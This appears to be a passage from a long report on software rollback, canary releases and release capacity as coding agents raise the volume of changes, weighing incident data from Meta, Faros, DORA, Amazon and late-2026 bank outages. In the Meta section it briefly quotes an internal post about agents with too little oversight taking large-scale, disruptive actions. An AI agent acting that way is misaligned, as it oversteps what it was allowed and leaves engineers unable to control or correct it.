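Slow detection is a particular problem for services that run AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. Microsoft doesn't allow publication of the actual times, so the study doesn't report how many minutes a rollback takes.

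### How often rollback ends an incident

Rollback ends a minority of serious incidents. Chen and colleagues found that it mitigated 15.2% of the severe AI-service incidents they studied (8.9% through deployment rollbacks and 6.3% through configuration rollbacks). Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because on-call engineers preferred faster remedies. Among the thirty incidents that Sillito and Kutomi studied, rollback helped resolve five and a newly deployed fix helped resolve seven.

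These figures understate how useful rollback is because they include incidents that no release caused, such as hardware failures. They also leave out most of the faulty changes that an automatic system withdraws so early that nobody records an incident.

Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of its 5,978 deployments of core payments software in 2022, according to its annual letter to customers (Stripe, 2023). It averaged 16.4 deployments a day, of which about three "failed to meet our acceptance criteria". These figures give some idea of how many rollbacks there could be.

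Stripe's reliability of more than 99.999% allows the equivalent of about 315 seconds of complete outage a year. If Stripe maintained this throughout 2022, the 1,100 rejected deployments each caused the equivalent of no more than 0.29 seconds of complete outage on average. If each deployment reached 1% of traffic, that would be 29 seconds in which every request to the canary failed. So Stripe must have caught most of the bad deployments very early, or many of them were nearly harmless, or many of the rollbacks were false alarms, or some combination of these. The letter doesn't give the number of false alarms.

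They also date from before coding agents were common, and they count deployments, each of which may contain several changes. They are therefore weak evidence of how often AI-written changes would need a rollback.

### What stays changed

A rollback brings back the old version of a program but does not undo what the new version has already done. Rolling back the checkout that cut saved addresses off after 40 characters stops further damage, but the shortened addresses stay in the database. The shop could restore the database from a midnight copy, but doing so at noon would delete about a million good orders.

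Repairing only the damaged rows is better, but the shop can do this only if it has recorded which version of the checkout wrote each row and what the row contained before. It has to start keeping these records before the faulty release, because a canary can overwrite the only copy of an address on its first request.

In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, an engineer started a rollback while a cache still held bad data. The previous version read that data and also appeared defective, so the engineer lost confidence and abandoned the rollback. An automatic system that checks error rates after a rollback could make the same mistake. paddo adds that caches around the internet can keep copies of a faulty page after the company has corrected the original.

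The shop also cannot recall messages it has sent. A three-hour canary at 1% exposure handles about 2,500 orders. If the new checkout e-mails each customer the wrong delivery date, the shop's only remedy is to send about 2,500 corrections. paddo recommends writing the code for such corrections in advance. The shop could also hold the canary's e-mails for ten minutes so that a quick rollback could cancel some of them.

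Phone apps are even harder to roll back, because the faulty version stays on customers' phones. Installed apps can also limit the shop's ability to roll back its servers. Suppose a new version of the app sends the discount code in a format that only the new checkout understands. If the shop rolls back the checkout, everyone who has updated the app will get errors. The old checkout therefore has to accept the new format before the shop releases the app.

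### Renaming a database column

Database changes can make a rollback impossible even when the new program has damaged no data. Suppose the shop asks its coding agent to rename the `addr` column in the orders table to `delivery_address`, and the agent does this and updates the checkout code in a single change.

As soon as the database renames the column, the 297 machines on the old version query a name that no longer exists, and their orders fail. The three canary machines still work, so a health check that compares the two groups will find far fewer errors in the canary and pass it. If an engineer rolls back the canary, those three machines will fail too. The shop has to rename the column back as well, or quickly put the new version on every machine without further testing.

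The same rename is much safer in six steps:

1. The shop adds an empty `delivery_address` column and leaves `addr` alone.
2. It releases a version that writes every address to both columns and still reads from `addr`.
3. It copies the older addresses into the new column and checks that the two columns match.
4. It releases a version that reads from `delivery_address` and still writes to both.
5. It releases a version that doesn't use `addr` at all.
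6. After a waiting period, it deletes `addr`.

If the version in step 4 has a fault, the shop can return to the version from step 2, because `addr` still holds every address. After step 5, the shop can still return to the version from step 4, but it can't safely return to the one from step 2, because `addr` no longer receives new addresses. Step 6 also rules out the version from step 4, which would try to write to a missing column. Before each of these two steps, the shop should wait until it no longer expects to need the version that step rules out.

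Even step 1 carries some risk, because nobody has tested the old program with the extra column. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that has no new features but can handle the new column. If the next version fails, the team can roll back to this one without changing the database.

The new column also has to allow blank values at first. An engineer's blog post on jaykoh.pages.dev (2026) describes a team that made a new column required in the same deployment that began filling it. The old version was still running and didn't fill the column, so the database rejected every new record from that version. The team lost 12 minutes of payment records.

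Engineers are tempted to skip steps because the full sequence is tedious and can take weeks. A coding agent could easily do most of that work. But if the request is just "rename this column", an agent may well do it in one step, and the tests will probably pass because they run only the new version. The shop could automatically reject any change that deletes or renames a column while a version it might roll back to still uses it.

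### Later changes that build on a faulty one

Removing a fault also gets harder as other changes build on it. Sillito and Kutomi note that rollback is a blunt tool and becomes more difficult when many other changes have gone in. Rolling back a version from last week would also withdraw every change made since. Reverting only the faulty change would keep the others, but some may not work without it.

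Reverting a change can cause problems that are inconvenient but easy to see. If a later change edited the same lines, the version-control software reports a conflict, and somebody has to decide what the code should be. If later code calls a function that the revert removes, the build or the tests will probably fail.

A revert can also silently break later code that relied on the reverted change. Suppose an agent mistakenly changes an order's stored total to include the delivery charge. A week later, another agent notices that refunds are too high and makes the refund service subtract the charge. A customer who paid $20 for a lamp and $5 for delivery now correctly gets $20 back. Then an engineer finds the original mistake and reverts it. The two changes are in different files, so there is no merge conflict. But for new orders of the same lamp, the stored total is now $20 and the refund service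 still subtracts $5, so the customer gets only $15 back.

Merging changes faster leaves less time for a clean revert. If one later change in 100 builds on the faulty one, the chance that none has done so after n changes is 0.99ⁿ. This chance falls to about half after 69 changes, which takes about three and a half days at 20 merges a day and about eight hours at 200. A canary at 1% exposure needed eight days to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. By then, the chance of a clean revert would be about 20% at 20 merges a day and practically zero at 200. It would be lower still if an agent built a feature in several steps, since each step depends on the one before.

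Individual changes from coding agents can merge quickly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that accepted performance fixes submitted by agents on GitHub merged after a median of 1.2 hours, with 49% merging within an hour. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it studied merged faster on average than those from people, though the reported effect size for merge time is negligible. One possible reason it gives is that the agents' changes are smaller and more focused.

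Small changes are easier to revert, and Intercom deploys often partly to keep each release small, with little that could go wrong. Small releases help most in the first minutes after a deployment. They help much less when a fault takes a week to appear, because hundreds of other small changes may have followed the one that caused it.

Changes in one service can also depend on another service's version. Hilton suggests assuming that any service might roll back by one version. If a change to the refund service needs a feature introduced in version 8 of the checkout, it should wait until the checkout reaches version 9, so that a rollback still leaves the feature in place. At Intercom, an automatic rollback removes six or seven versions, so waiting for one extra version isn't enough. A team releasing that fast would do better to wait for a fixed time, such as a day.

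The shop could also check which changes it can still remove. Every night, an agent could prepare a revert of each risky change from the past month and run the tests on the result. When a revert first fails, the shop would know that it can no longer remove that change easily. It could then keep the change's feature flag longer, or have someone read the code before more changes build on it.

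## What the records show about AI-written changes in production

How often a company needs these corrections depends on how many of its agent's changes are faulty. If it withdraws one change in 200, it can treat each case as an exception, but at one in ten it will spend much of its time on withdrawals and repairs.

The best evidence would be companies' records of their changes and failures, but companies rarely publish these. Vendors that collect data from many customers' systems cover more teams, but it is harder to know what each customer counted. Surveys are weaker still, because they record what people believe about their failures.

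### Meta's changes and incidents

In August 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's plan to have AI agents take over much of its employees' work. Katie Paul reported it from scores of internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

According to TechSpot's summary, code changes to Meta's internal software platforms and infrastructure rose 220% from a year earlier, while new or upgraded features that reached users rose only 36%. Over the same period, major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time employees spent responding to them rose 70%. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

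If all the figures cover the same systems, Meta made 3.2 times as many changes and had 1.4 times as many incidents. Incidents per change would then have fallen to 1.4/3.2, or about 44% of the earlier level. Other pairs of figures give less encouraging results:

| Rate at Meta | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Major incidents per code change | down 56% |
| Major incidents per feature | up 3% |
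| Code changes per feature | up 135% |
| Response time per incident | up 21% |

The first two rates differ so much because each feature came with more than twice as many code changes as before. Much of the extra work may not have been meant for users, or agents may have split the same work into smaller changes. If an agent delivers in five changes what an engineer would have delivered in two, incidents per change fall by 60% even though the software is no safer.

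A lower rate also didn't mean less harm. Suppose the shop goes from 20 changes a day to 64, and from ten serious incidents a year to 14. Each change is less than half as likely to cause a serious incident, but customers still experience four more incidents a year.

Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, attributes the change and feature figures, but not the incident count, to an early June post by Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth. The 220% increase in changes is for internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incident count may cover the whole company. If company-wide changes rose by less than 40%, incidents per change went up.

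Meta also cut 10% of its workforce in May, and some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% through layoffs and transfers. Losing people who know a system can make incidents longer and more frequent, whoever writes the code. Some major incidents don't start with a code change. In June, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by exploiting Meta's AI support bot. That was a failure of an AI product, so it isn't evidence about AI-written code.

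Meta's engineers did see a connection with AI. TechSpot quotes an internal post from April about agents with too little oversight taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In March, infrastructure teams had begun to warn about AI-generated code.

An incident count leaves out the faults that Meta's health checks stopped, so even a perfect count would not show how many changes were sound. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, 1% are faulty, and its checks stop 90 of the 100 faults, leaving ten incidents. The next year it merges 32,000 changes and has 14 incidents. The code may have improved, so that only 140 changes were faulty and the checks stopped 126. Or the checks may have improved while 1% of changes were still faulty, so that they stopped 306 of 320. In the second case, the company withdrew more than three times as many changes as the year before.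 Its rollback records would show which case was true, but Meta hasn't published a rollback figure.

### Faros's data from 22,000 developers

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* appears to contradict the optimistic reading of Meta's figures. Faros, which sells software that measures how engineering teams work, analysed about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. The records came from task trackers, code repositories, incident-management tools and similar systems. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use with the two with the most. Incidents per merged pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters.

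The rise in incidents per pull request, to 3.43 times the earlier level, is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same Faros report. Monthly incidents rose only 57.9%, which would mean the number of pull requests fell by 54%. But Faros also found that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. All three figures could describe the same teams only if those teams had lost about 60% of their developers.

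The figures more likely come from different groups of teams. Faros reports any statistically significant measure for which at least six companies supplied data, so one measure can be based on far fewer teams than another. Averaging the teams' percentage changes could also inflate the result. Suppose one team goes from one incident per 100 pull requests to six, a rise of 500%, and another goes from ten to nine, a fall of 10%. The average change is a rise of 245%, but the two teams together go from 11 incidents per 200 pull requests to 15, a rise of 36%. Faros doesn't explain in its description of its method how it combined the teams' percentages.

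The bug figures are much more consistent with each other. Bugs per pull request rose 28.7% and pull requests per developer rose 16.2%, so bugs per developer should have risen by about 50%. Faros measured 54%. A 29% rise in bugs per pull request is therefore easier to believe than a tripling of incidents.

Pull requests also grew 51.3% longer on average. Dividing bugs by pull request length gives about 15% fewer bugs per changed line, though this is a rough calculation from averages that may cover different teams. Faros has not yet adjusted its results for size but says it intends to. The bug rate per change still matters because the release system withdraws whole changes.

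The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. AI use grew over the two years, so most teams' high-use quarters probably came later than their low-use ones. A team that installed a better alerting tool between those quarters would record more incidents even if its software hadn't changed. Merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed also rose 31.3%. The missing reviews may have caused some of the damage, which would be evidence for keeping reviews.

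Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data. Faros mostly measured people who used AI to write code and then submitted it themselves, so its results are weak evidence about coding agents that work alone. Faros expects far worse results if companies remove those people from the process, but it has no data on that.

### Why the two sources disagree

Different definitions could explain much of the contrast. Meta counted major incidents, while Faros's customers each decide what to enter in their incident tools, and some may enter every brief alarm. Changes at Meta may also have become smaller while pull requests at Faros's customers became larger. If so, incidents per change would fall at Meta and rise at Faros's customers, even if the code were equally good.

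Selection also affects these figures. Meta is one company with an unusually elaborate release system, and its incident figures became public through an investigation into a plan that had gone badly. Faros's data come from companies that chose to buy its product. Faros also gains from alarming results, since it recommends measurement and better guidance for coding agents. It put the tripling of incidents per pull request in its summary and the much smaller rise in monthly incidents further back.

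Both sources report more incidents overall, with major incidents up 40% at Meta and monthly incidents up 58% among Faros's customers. A company that greatly increases its use of AI should probably plan for more incidents in total, even if each change is as safe as before or safer. It is unclear from this evidence whether an average AI-written change is more dangerous than an average human-written one.

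### Reverts and repairs

Another way to judge a change is to see whether anyone later removes or repairs it. Faros measured code churn, the number of lines deleted for every line added, and found that it rose 861%. This could mean that developers accept poor AI-written code and soon replace it, or that AI has made it practical to clear out old systems. Faros acknowledges that its data can't distinguish the two.

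The rise seems too large to come from ordinary repairs alone. A team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96. If those deletions were all repairs, hardly any new code would stay in place, so large clean-ups in some teams probably account for much of the increase.

Counting reverts in public repositories would be more direct, since a revert usually names the change it undoes. But the count depends on how long each change has been in use. If faults take 60 days to find on average, and each remaining fault is equally likely to be found on any day, a study that follows each change for 30 days would count about 39% of the reverts, while one that follows them for a year would count nearly all. Comparing last month's agent-written changes with last year's human ones would therefore make the agents look much better than they are.

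Revert counts can also make agents look worse. A small, separate change is easy to revert, while engineers may have to fix a large one with a further change. If agents write smaller changes, more of their faults will be recorded as reverts and more of the human faults as ordinary repairs. Researchers have found that agents' pull requests on GitHub merge quickly, but that doesn't help compare faults, because merging happens before anyone knows how a change behaves in use.

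Many AI-written changes also never reach production. LinearB (2026), which also sells engineering measurements, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of those written without AI. Reviewers may reject some because nobody wanted them or a better version exists. But if they also reject the worst code, the changes that reach production are better on average than the ones the AI submitted.

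Suppose an agent submits 100 changes and ten are faulty. Reviewers reject 60, including eight of the faulty ones, and merge the other 40, of which two (5%) are faulty. If the company takes this low rate as proof that the agent is reliable and stops reviewing, all 100 changes will merge and 10% will be faulty. Records from companies that still review their code will therefore tend to overstate how well correction after release would work without review.

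### What DORA and other surveys found

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, relies mainly on surveys. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data. It examines throughput, meaning how much software teams deliver and how quickly, and instability, meaning how often their deployments fail or need rework.

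In 2024, DORA linked AI use to lower throughput. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. According to TechTarget, DORA's Nathen Harvey was not surprised that throughput improves "first before instability goes down".

Among people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, those who use AI more also tend to report better code, according to the result RedMonk quotes. Better code and less stable delivery can both be true if a team delivers a lot more code, or if its tests and release process haven't kept up. But the same people reported their AI use, code quality and failures, so a general enthusiasm for AI could influence several of their answers. This makes the reported instability somewhat more convincing, because enthusiasm would lead people to report fewer failures.

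DORA's 2026 report on the financial return on AI tools includes a sample calculation in which the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure needing urgent attention, rises from 5% to 6%. This adds $344,000 to the cost of downtime. InfoQ (2026) makes clear that DORA assumed this rise, based on the link it found in 2025, and did not measure it.

As an illustration, if a shop deploys 20 changes a day, one at a time, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, it goes from 1 failure a day to 1.2. If agents also double the number of deployments, it has 2.4 failures a day, and most of the increase comes from the extra deployments. A 6% failure rate is well below the 18% of deployments that Stripe rolled back, so correction could stay exceptional in the sense the argument requires, provided the shop can handle the total number of failures.

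Faros and DORA disagree about who is at risk. DORA concluded that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, so well-run organisations benefit and struggling ones get worse. Faros found the same decline in companies with strong engineering practices, and argues that surveys miss problems that build up after the code leaves the developer. Faros's records are better evidence of incidents than opinions are, but Faros sampled its own customers, and its incident figures are inconsistent with each other.

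Other surveys mostly record engineers' worries. *AI in engineering* (2026), by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code, and describes growing concern about the size of pull requests, confidence in changes and failure rates. Engineers and managers who say in a survey that AI-written code causes more failures may be right, but they may also remember the failures in which somebody mentioned AI and forget the rest.

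These figures can go out of date quickly. Faros's analysis ended in March 2026, and DORA's survey is from 2025. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code, has more recent data from over 22 million automated workflows in August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the success rate of builds and tests on the main branch (the shared code) had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Better models, better tests or smaller changes may each be part of the reason. These checks run before deployment, so the recovery doesn't show that fewer faults reach users.

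### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Many people took a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026 as proof that AI-written code is dangerous. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, a six-hour outage locked customers out of the checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at about 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

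The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025 and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper saw both versions.

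Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the outages reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this user error, and said its systems had allowed the error to have a wider effect than it should have.

This is the most authoritative account of the March outages, so they can't count as failures of AI-written changes. But Amazon sells AI tools and has an interest in the answer. Its correction also covers outages within about a week, whereas the note described a trend over several months. Both could be accurate if AI-assisted changes had contributed to earlier incidents. Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is also debatable, since the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. A record that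 listed only who wrote each change would not capture this kind of failure.

What Amazon did next was also disputed. Early reports said junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule for engineers who use AI, and confirmed only that it had dealt with the issue and updated its internal guidance.

Internal documents reported by several outlets instead describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers changing these systems would need additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. The rules apply whether or not anyone used AI, so they are compatible with Amazon's denial. If the reports are right, a company with very mature staged rollouts responded to these outages by adding more checks before release, at least for systems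 where mistakes do the most harm.

A few weeks earlier, Amazon had disputed another Financial Times story, about a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers their spending. The newspaper had blamed AI, but Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and that a manual action could have caused the same interruption. It affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions. In this case Amazon did announce a new requirement, mandatory peer review for access to production.

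### The missing records

A company could answer the question much better by recording four facts about every change: who or what drafted it, who reviewed it and how closely, what happened during its rollout, and which later failures engineers traced to it. Each published source has only some of these. Meta has counted changes and incidents, but its public figures don't connect them. Faros connects pull requests with incidents but judges AI's effect mainly from how much each team used it. In its study of automatic code review, Meta traced incidents to particular changes, but only low-risk ones.

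Such records would have to be large. Suppose 1% of human-written changes and 2% of AI-written ones are faulty. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the shop would need about 2,300 changes of each kind to detect the difference. At ten of each a day, that takes 230 days. If serious faults occur in one in 2,000 human-written changes and one in 1,000 AI-written ones, the shop would need about 47,000 of each kind, which would take 13 years at the same rate. A company that merges 10,000 changes a day could collect that many in under ten days, but would then have to wait for slow faults to appear.

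A large sample would not correct for differences in the work that agents and engineers do. If the agent changes button labels and engineers change the payment code, the agent's record will look better even if it writes worse code. The comparison is fair only if the company assigns similar tasks at random, or at least compares changes to the same parts of the code. A fair comparison also gets harder as AI writes more of the code, because few purely human changes are left to compare with.

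The shop could check whether its agent's changes are sound enough, without comparing them to human changes, by having an engineer thoroughly review a random one in ten of the agent's low-risk changes after the usual automated checks. At 20 low-risk changes a day, the engineer would review two. If the engineer found no serious fault in 300 changes over 150 days, then by the rule of three, fewer than 1% of the agent's low-risk changes would be expected to have a serious fault that such a review can find.

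## Whether the machinery keeps up with the number of changes

Even if 99% of the agent's changes are sound, the shop still has to release them, and one service can complete only a limited number of rollouts in a day. If a checkout rollout takes four hours and only one runs at a time, six fit into a day. Each rollout then carries three or four changes if 20 are merged a day, and ten if 60 are merged.

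### Queues and batches

One faulty change is enough to fail a whole batch. If 1% of changes are faulty, the chance that a batch of n changes contains at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Merged changes a day | Changes per rollout | Chance of at least one fault | Extra trials to find one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10% | 3 or 4 |
| 180 | 30 | 26% | 4 or 5 |
| 600 | 100 | 63% | 6 or 7 |

When a batch fails, the shop rolls back the good changes along with the bad one. It can then search for the bad change by repeatedly halving the batch. It releases five of the ten changes, and if those pass, the fault must be among the other five. If every trial takes a full four-hour rollout, the search takes 12 to 16 hours.

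The search also uses rollouts that the shop needs for new changes. A batch of ten fails about one time in ten and then needs 3.4 extra rollouts on average, so the average batch takes 1.3 rollouts. The shop gets through about 45 changes a day instead of 60, even if the good changes from failed batches can join later batches without slowing them down. After two weeks, about 210 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost five days. Batches of 16 would just about keep up.

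Making batches bigger soon stops helping. Each rollout either passes or fails, which gives at most one bit of information. If 1% of changes are faulty, sorting the good from the bad takes at least −(0.01 log₂ 0.01 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99), or 0.081 bits per change. One rollout can therefore sort at most about 12 changes on average, and six rollouts a day can sort about 74, however cleverly the shop chooses its batches. The same release system could handle more changes if the agent made fewer faulty ones, up to about 530 a day if 0.1% were faulty, but only 21 if 5% were.

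Engineers can often overcome this limit, because a failed rollout usually provides more information than just pass or fail. For example, the error message may name a function that only one change in the batch touched. AI may be good at using such evidence to trace failures. In June 2026, Vercel announced an agent that can connect an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommend a fix for a person to approve.

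A subtle fault may leave no such clue. A rise in the error rate from 0.10% to 0.11% takes eight days to detect at 1% exposure, so repeatedly halving a batch of ten to find the cause would take another 24 to 32 days. Halving also fails if the fault needs two changes together and they end up in different halves, because both halves then pass.

### Shorter waits, overlapping rollouts and more flags

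The shop could cut each rollout from four hours to 15 minutes and run 96 a day, enough to release all 60 changes separately. But each canary would handle only about 1,040 requests, with about one ordinary error. The change that raises the error rate to 0.5% would raise that to about five. If the shop rejected any change whose canary had six or more errors, false alarms would be rare, but it would miss this fault 58% of the time. With an hour of data and a similarly low rate of false alarms, it would miss the fault about 1.4% of the time.

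A larger canary can make up for some of this. Sending 4% of traffic to the new version for 15 minutes gives as much evidence as sending 1% for an hour, and a fault that breaks a steady share of requests does the same total harm either way. But if the change breaks every order, the larger canary affects four times as many customers before anyone can react. A 15-minute canary at noon also won't reveal a memory leak or a fault that appears only at the evening peak.

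The shop could also run rollouts at the same time. If every canary needs three machines of its own, 100 canaries would occupy all 300 machines and leave no control group. The canaries also test the changes separately, so combining the changes that passed produces a version that nobody has tested.

Feature flags remove the need for separate machines. All 100 changes can be live on the same machines, each for its own random 1% of customers. The comparisons stay fair because errors from one change fall evenly on the canaries and control groups of the other 99. However, 63% of customers would have at least one of the new changes. And if one change slowed the shared database, everybody's requests would slow down, so the shop couldn't tell from the comparisons which of the 100 changes was the cause.

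Changes may also interfere with one another. Ten live changes form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. If one pair in 10,000 interacts badly, the chance of at least one bad pair is under 0.5% with ten changes and 39% with 100. As with any combination of flags, the problem might not appear until both changes had been rolled out more widely.

A flag for each change lets the shop find which change caused a failure, even if it doesn't overlap so many rollouts. The shop can install 60 changes in one deployment, all turned off, then release them one by one and withdraw only those that fail. But if each flag stays for two weeks, there will be 840 flags at any time. Removing a flag takes another change, so the agent would have to submit 120 changes a day instead of 60. Some changes, such as an upgrade to a library that the whole program uses, are also hard to put behind a flag.

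A company can also slow its agents down. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes an automated system in which AI agents find work, write the code, review it and merge it. When more than ten pull requests are open, the system starts no new work and finishes the open ones until fewer than five remain. The shop could likewise pause its agent whenever 30 changes were queued for release. Batches would stay small, but the agent would produce only as much as the release system could handle.

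### More rollouts, more false alarms

Suppose each rollout has five stages with 20 health checks each, and every check has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing a healthy change. If the checks fail independently, about 9.5% of healthy rollouts will stop on a false alarm. A team doing six rollouts a day would get about four false alarms a week. A team releasing 60 changes a day, each in its own rollout, would get between five and six a day.

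If 1% of the 60 daily changes are faulty and the checks catch 90% of those, the shop gets about one justified alarm every two days, and ten false alarms for each justified one. At half an hour per alarm, an engineer would spend about three hours a day investigating. At 600 changes a day, investigating would take four engineers all day.

Engineers at Meta began to ignore frequent false alarms, and KL and colleagues add that the alarms left more services running a mix of old and new versions. An engineer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one, and the faulty change then goes out to everyone even though the check caught it.

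Releasing changes in batches of ten keeps false alarms down to four a week, but the shop has to search every failed batch for the change that caused the failure. Releasing each change separately makes the cause obvious but produces ten times as many false alarms.

Using the same approximation as for rare faults, a check with about 35% more requests can raise a tenth as many false alarms from random noise and still catch as many real faults. More data doesn't help if the alarms come from trouble at the payment provider or in another team's service. Meta reduced its false-positive rate by more than three-quarters in a year, but if that rate is a share of healthy releases, a fourfold rise in releases would bring the number of false alarms most of the way back to its earlier level.

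### How many changes agents already start

In June 2026, Vercel said agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. Vercel (2026) later reported in a conference recap that its developers' agent-triggered deployments had grown 28-fold over 12 months. According to paddo, chief executive Guillermo Rauch put the total at around six million deployments a day.

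Many of these deployments never reach customers. Vercel gives every commit (a saved set of edits) its own preview, a working copy of the site at a separate web address. An agent that saves ten attempts can create ten deployments before anyone releases anything. paddo reads the figures as describing who starts changes, not production traffic. Suppose agents and people each start half of all deployments, and one in ten of the agents' deployments goes to production, compared with half of the people's. Agents would then account for only about 17% of production releases.

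As another rough indication, Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found visible signs of an agent on 17.8% of them. This misses agents that leave no mark, and public projects may differ from companies' private code, so the share of AI-written changes in production is uncertain. But the number of agent-started deployments has grown faster than companies could hire people to watch them.

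### The November 2026 outages and rushed security patches

In mid-November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages within a week, and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. It quotes no official blaming a cyberattack.

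*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA told Congress much the same. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) points out that the Washington Sun relied on three anonymous sources, and finds that official explanations from JPMorgan and the NSA contradict them. Six days later, Bank of America's CEO, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for the recent glitches (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). His statement is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, though a bank may prefer this explanation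 to others.

Government officials were more cautious. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents unrelated but acknowledged that security updates can cause temporary instability. The regulator Jonathan Gould described JPMorgan's outage as isolated but planned an investigation. These statements don't rule out hurried patching. Two banks rushing for the same reason could each break a different system with a different patch, and the incidents would still be unrelated.

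None of these accounts establishes that AI wrote the faulty patches. AI found the flaws, and people appear to have done much of the repair work. Forlini cites a CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The outages are therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code but, if the explanation is right, better evidence that a release process can fail when too many changes arrive at once, whoever wrote them.

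The number of patches has risen. Kitson, citing data from the security company Qualys, reports that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. No customer uses every affected product, but if a company installed 1,200 fixes together and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something there, the chance of at least one failure would be about 70%, and somebody would have to work out which of the 1,200 fixes caused it.

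Security patches are also harder to delay than other changes, because every unpatched machine stays open to attack. Suppose 1% of patches cause an outage that costs $1 million, and a one-day canary would catch 80% of those patches. Waiting a day then saves an average of $8,000 per patch. If a break-in would cost $10 million, waiting loses more money than it saves when it raises the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 1,250.

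Kitson also gives a reason not to rush every patch. Attackers had exploited just over 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly documented in 2026. Most patches could probably have waited for a full canary, but a company can't be sure beforehand which ones. It can at least rush patches for systems that outsiders can reach and send the rest through the normal stages.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune that the rush may be temporary. He hopes discoveries of security flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair old software. That may happen, since a company can gradually clear its backlog of flaws. But new features have no such backlog to run out, and coding agents can keep producing them.

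### Letting machines set the pace

People who favour correction after release can reply that machines can both write and judge changes. A program could score each change for risk, then release low-risk changes quickly in large batches and high-risk ones in small batches with longer bake times.

Rating changes by risk could save a lot of work even if it detected no extra faults. Suppose the program rates 50 of the shop's 60 daily changes as low-risk, with a fault rate of 0.2%, and the other ten as high-risk, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is still 1%. The shop could release the 50 in two batches of 25 and use its other four rollouts for the ten, two or three at a time. The failed batches would usually be small, so the shop would need about one extra trial a day to find the faulty changes instead of two. But a change wrongly rated low-risk would go out with 24 others and get little attention.

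Companies already use risk scores to decide which pull requests need human review. According to Vercel's recap of its London conference, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of low-risk pull requests, while a two-line change to authentication still goes to a person. This frees up reviewers but sends changes to the release system faster, which could lengthen the queue there.

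KL and colleagues describe Meta's pilot of risk prediction in its release system, which covers about 5% of services. A model combining many small decision trees predicts each deployment's chance of failing from recent health check results, how much the measurements vary, the size of the deployment and the type of service. So far, Meta uses the predictions to recommend limits for health checks, not to set the pace of rollouts.

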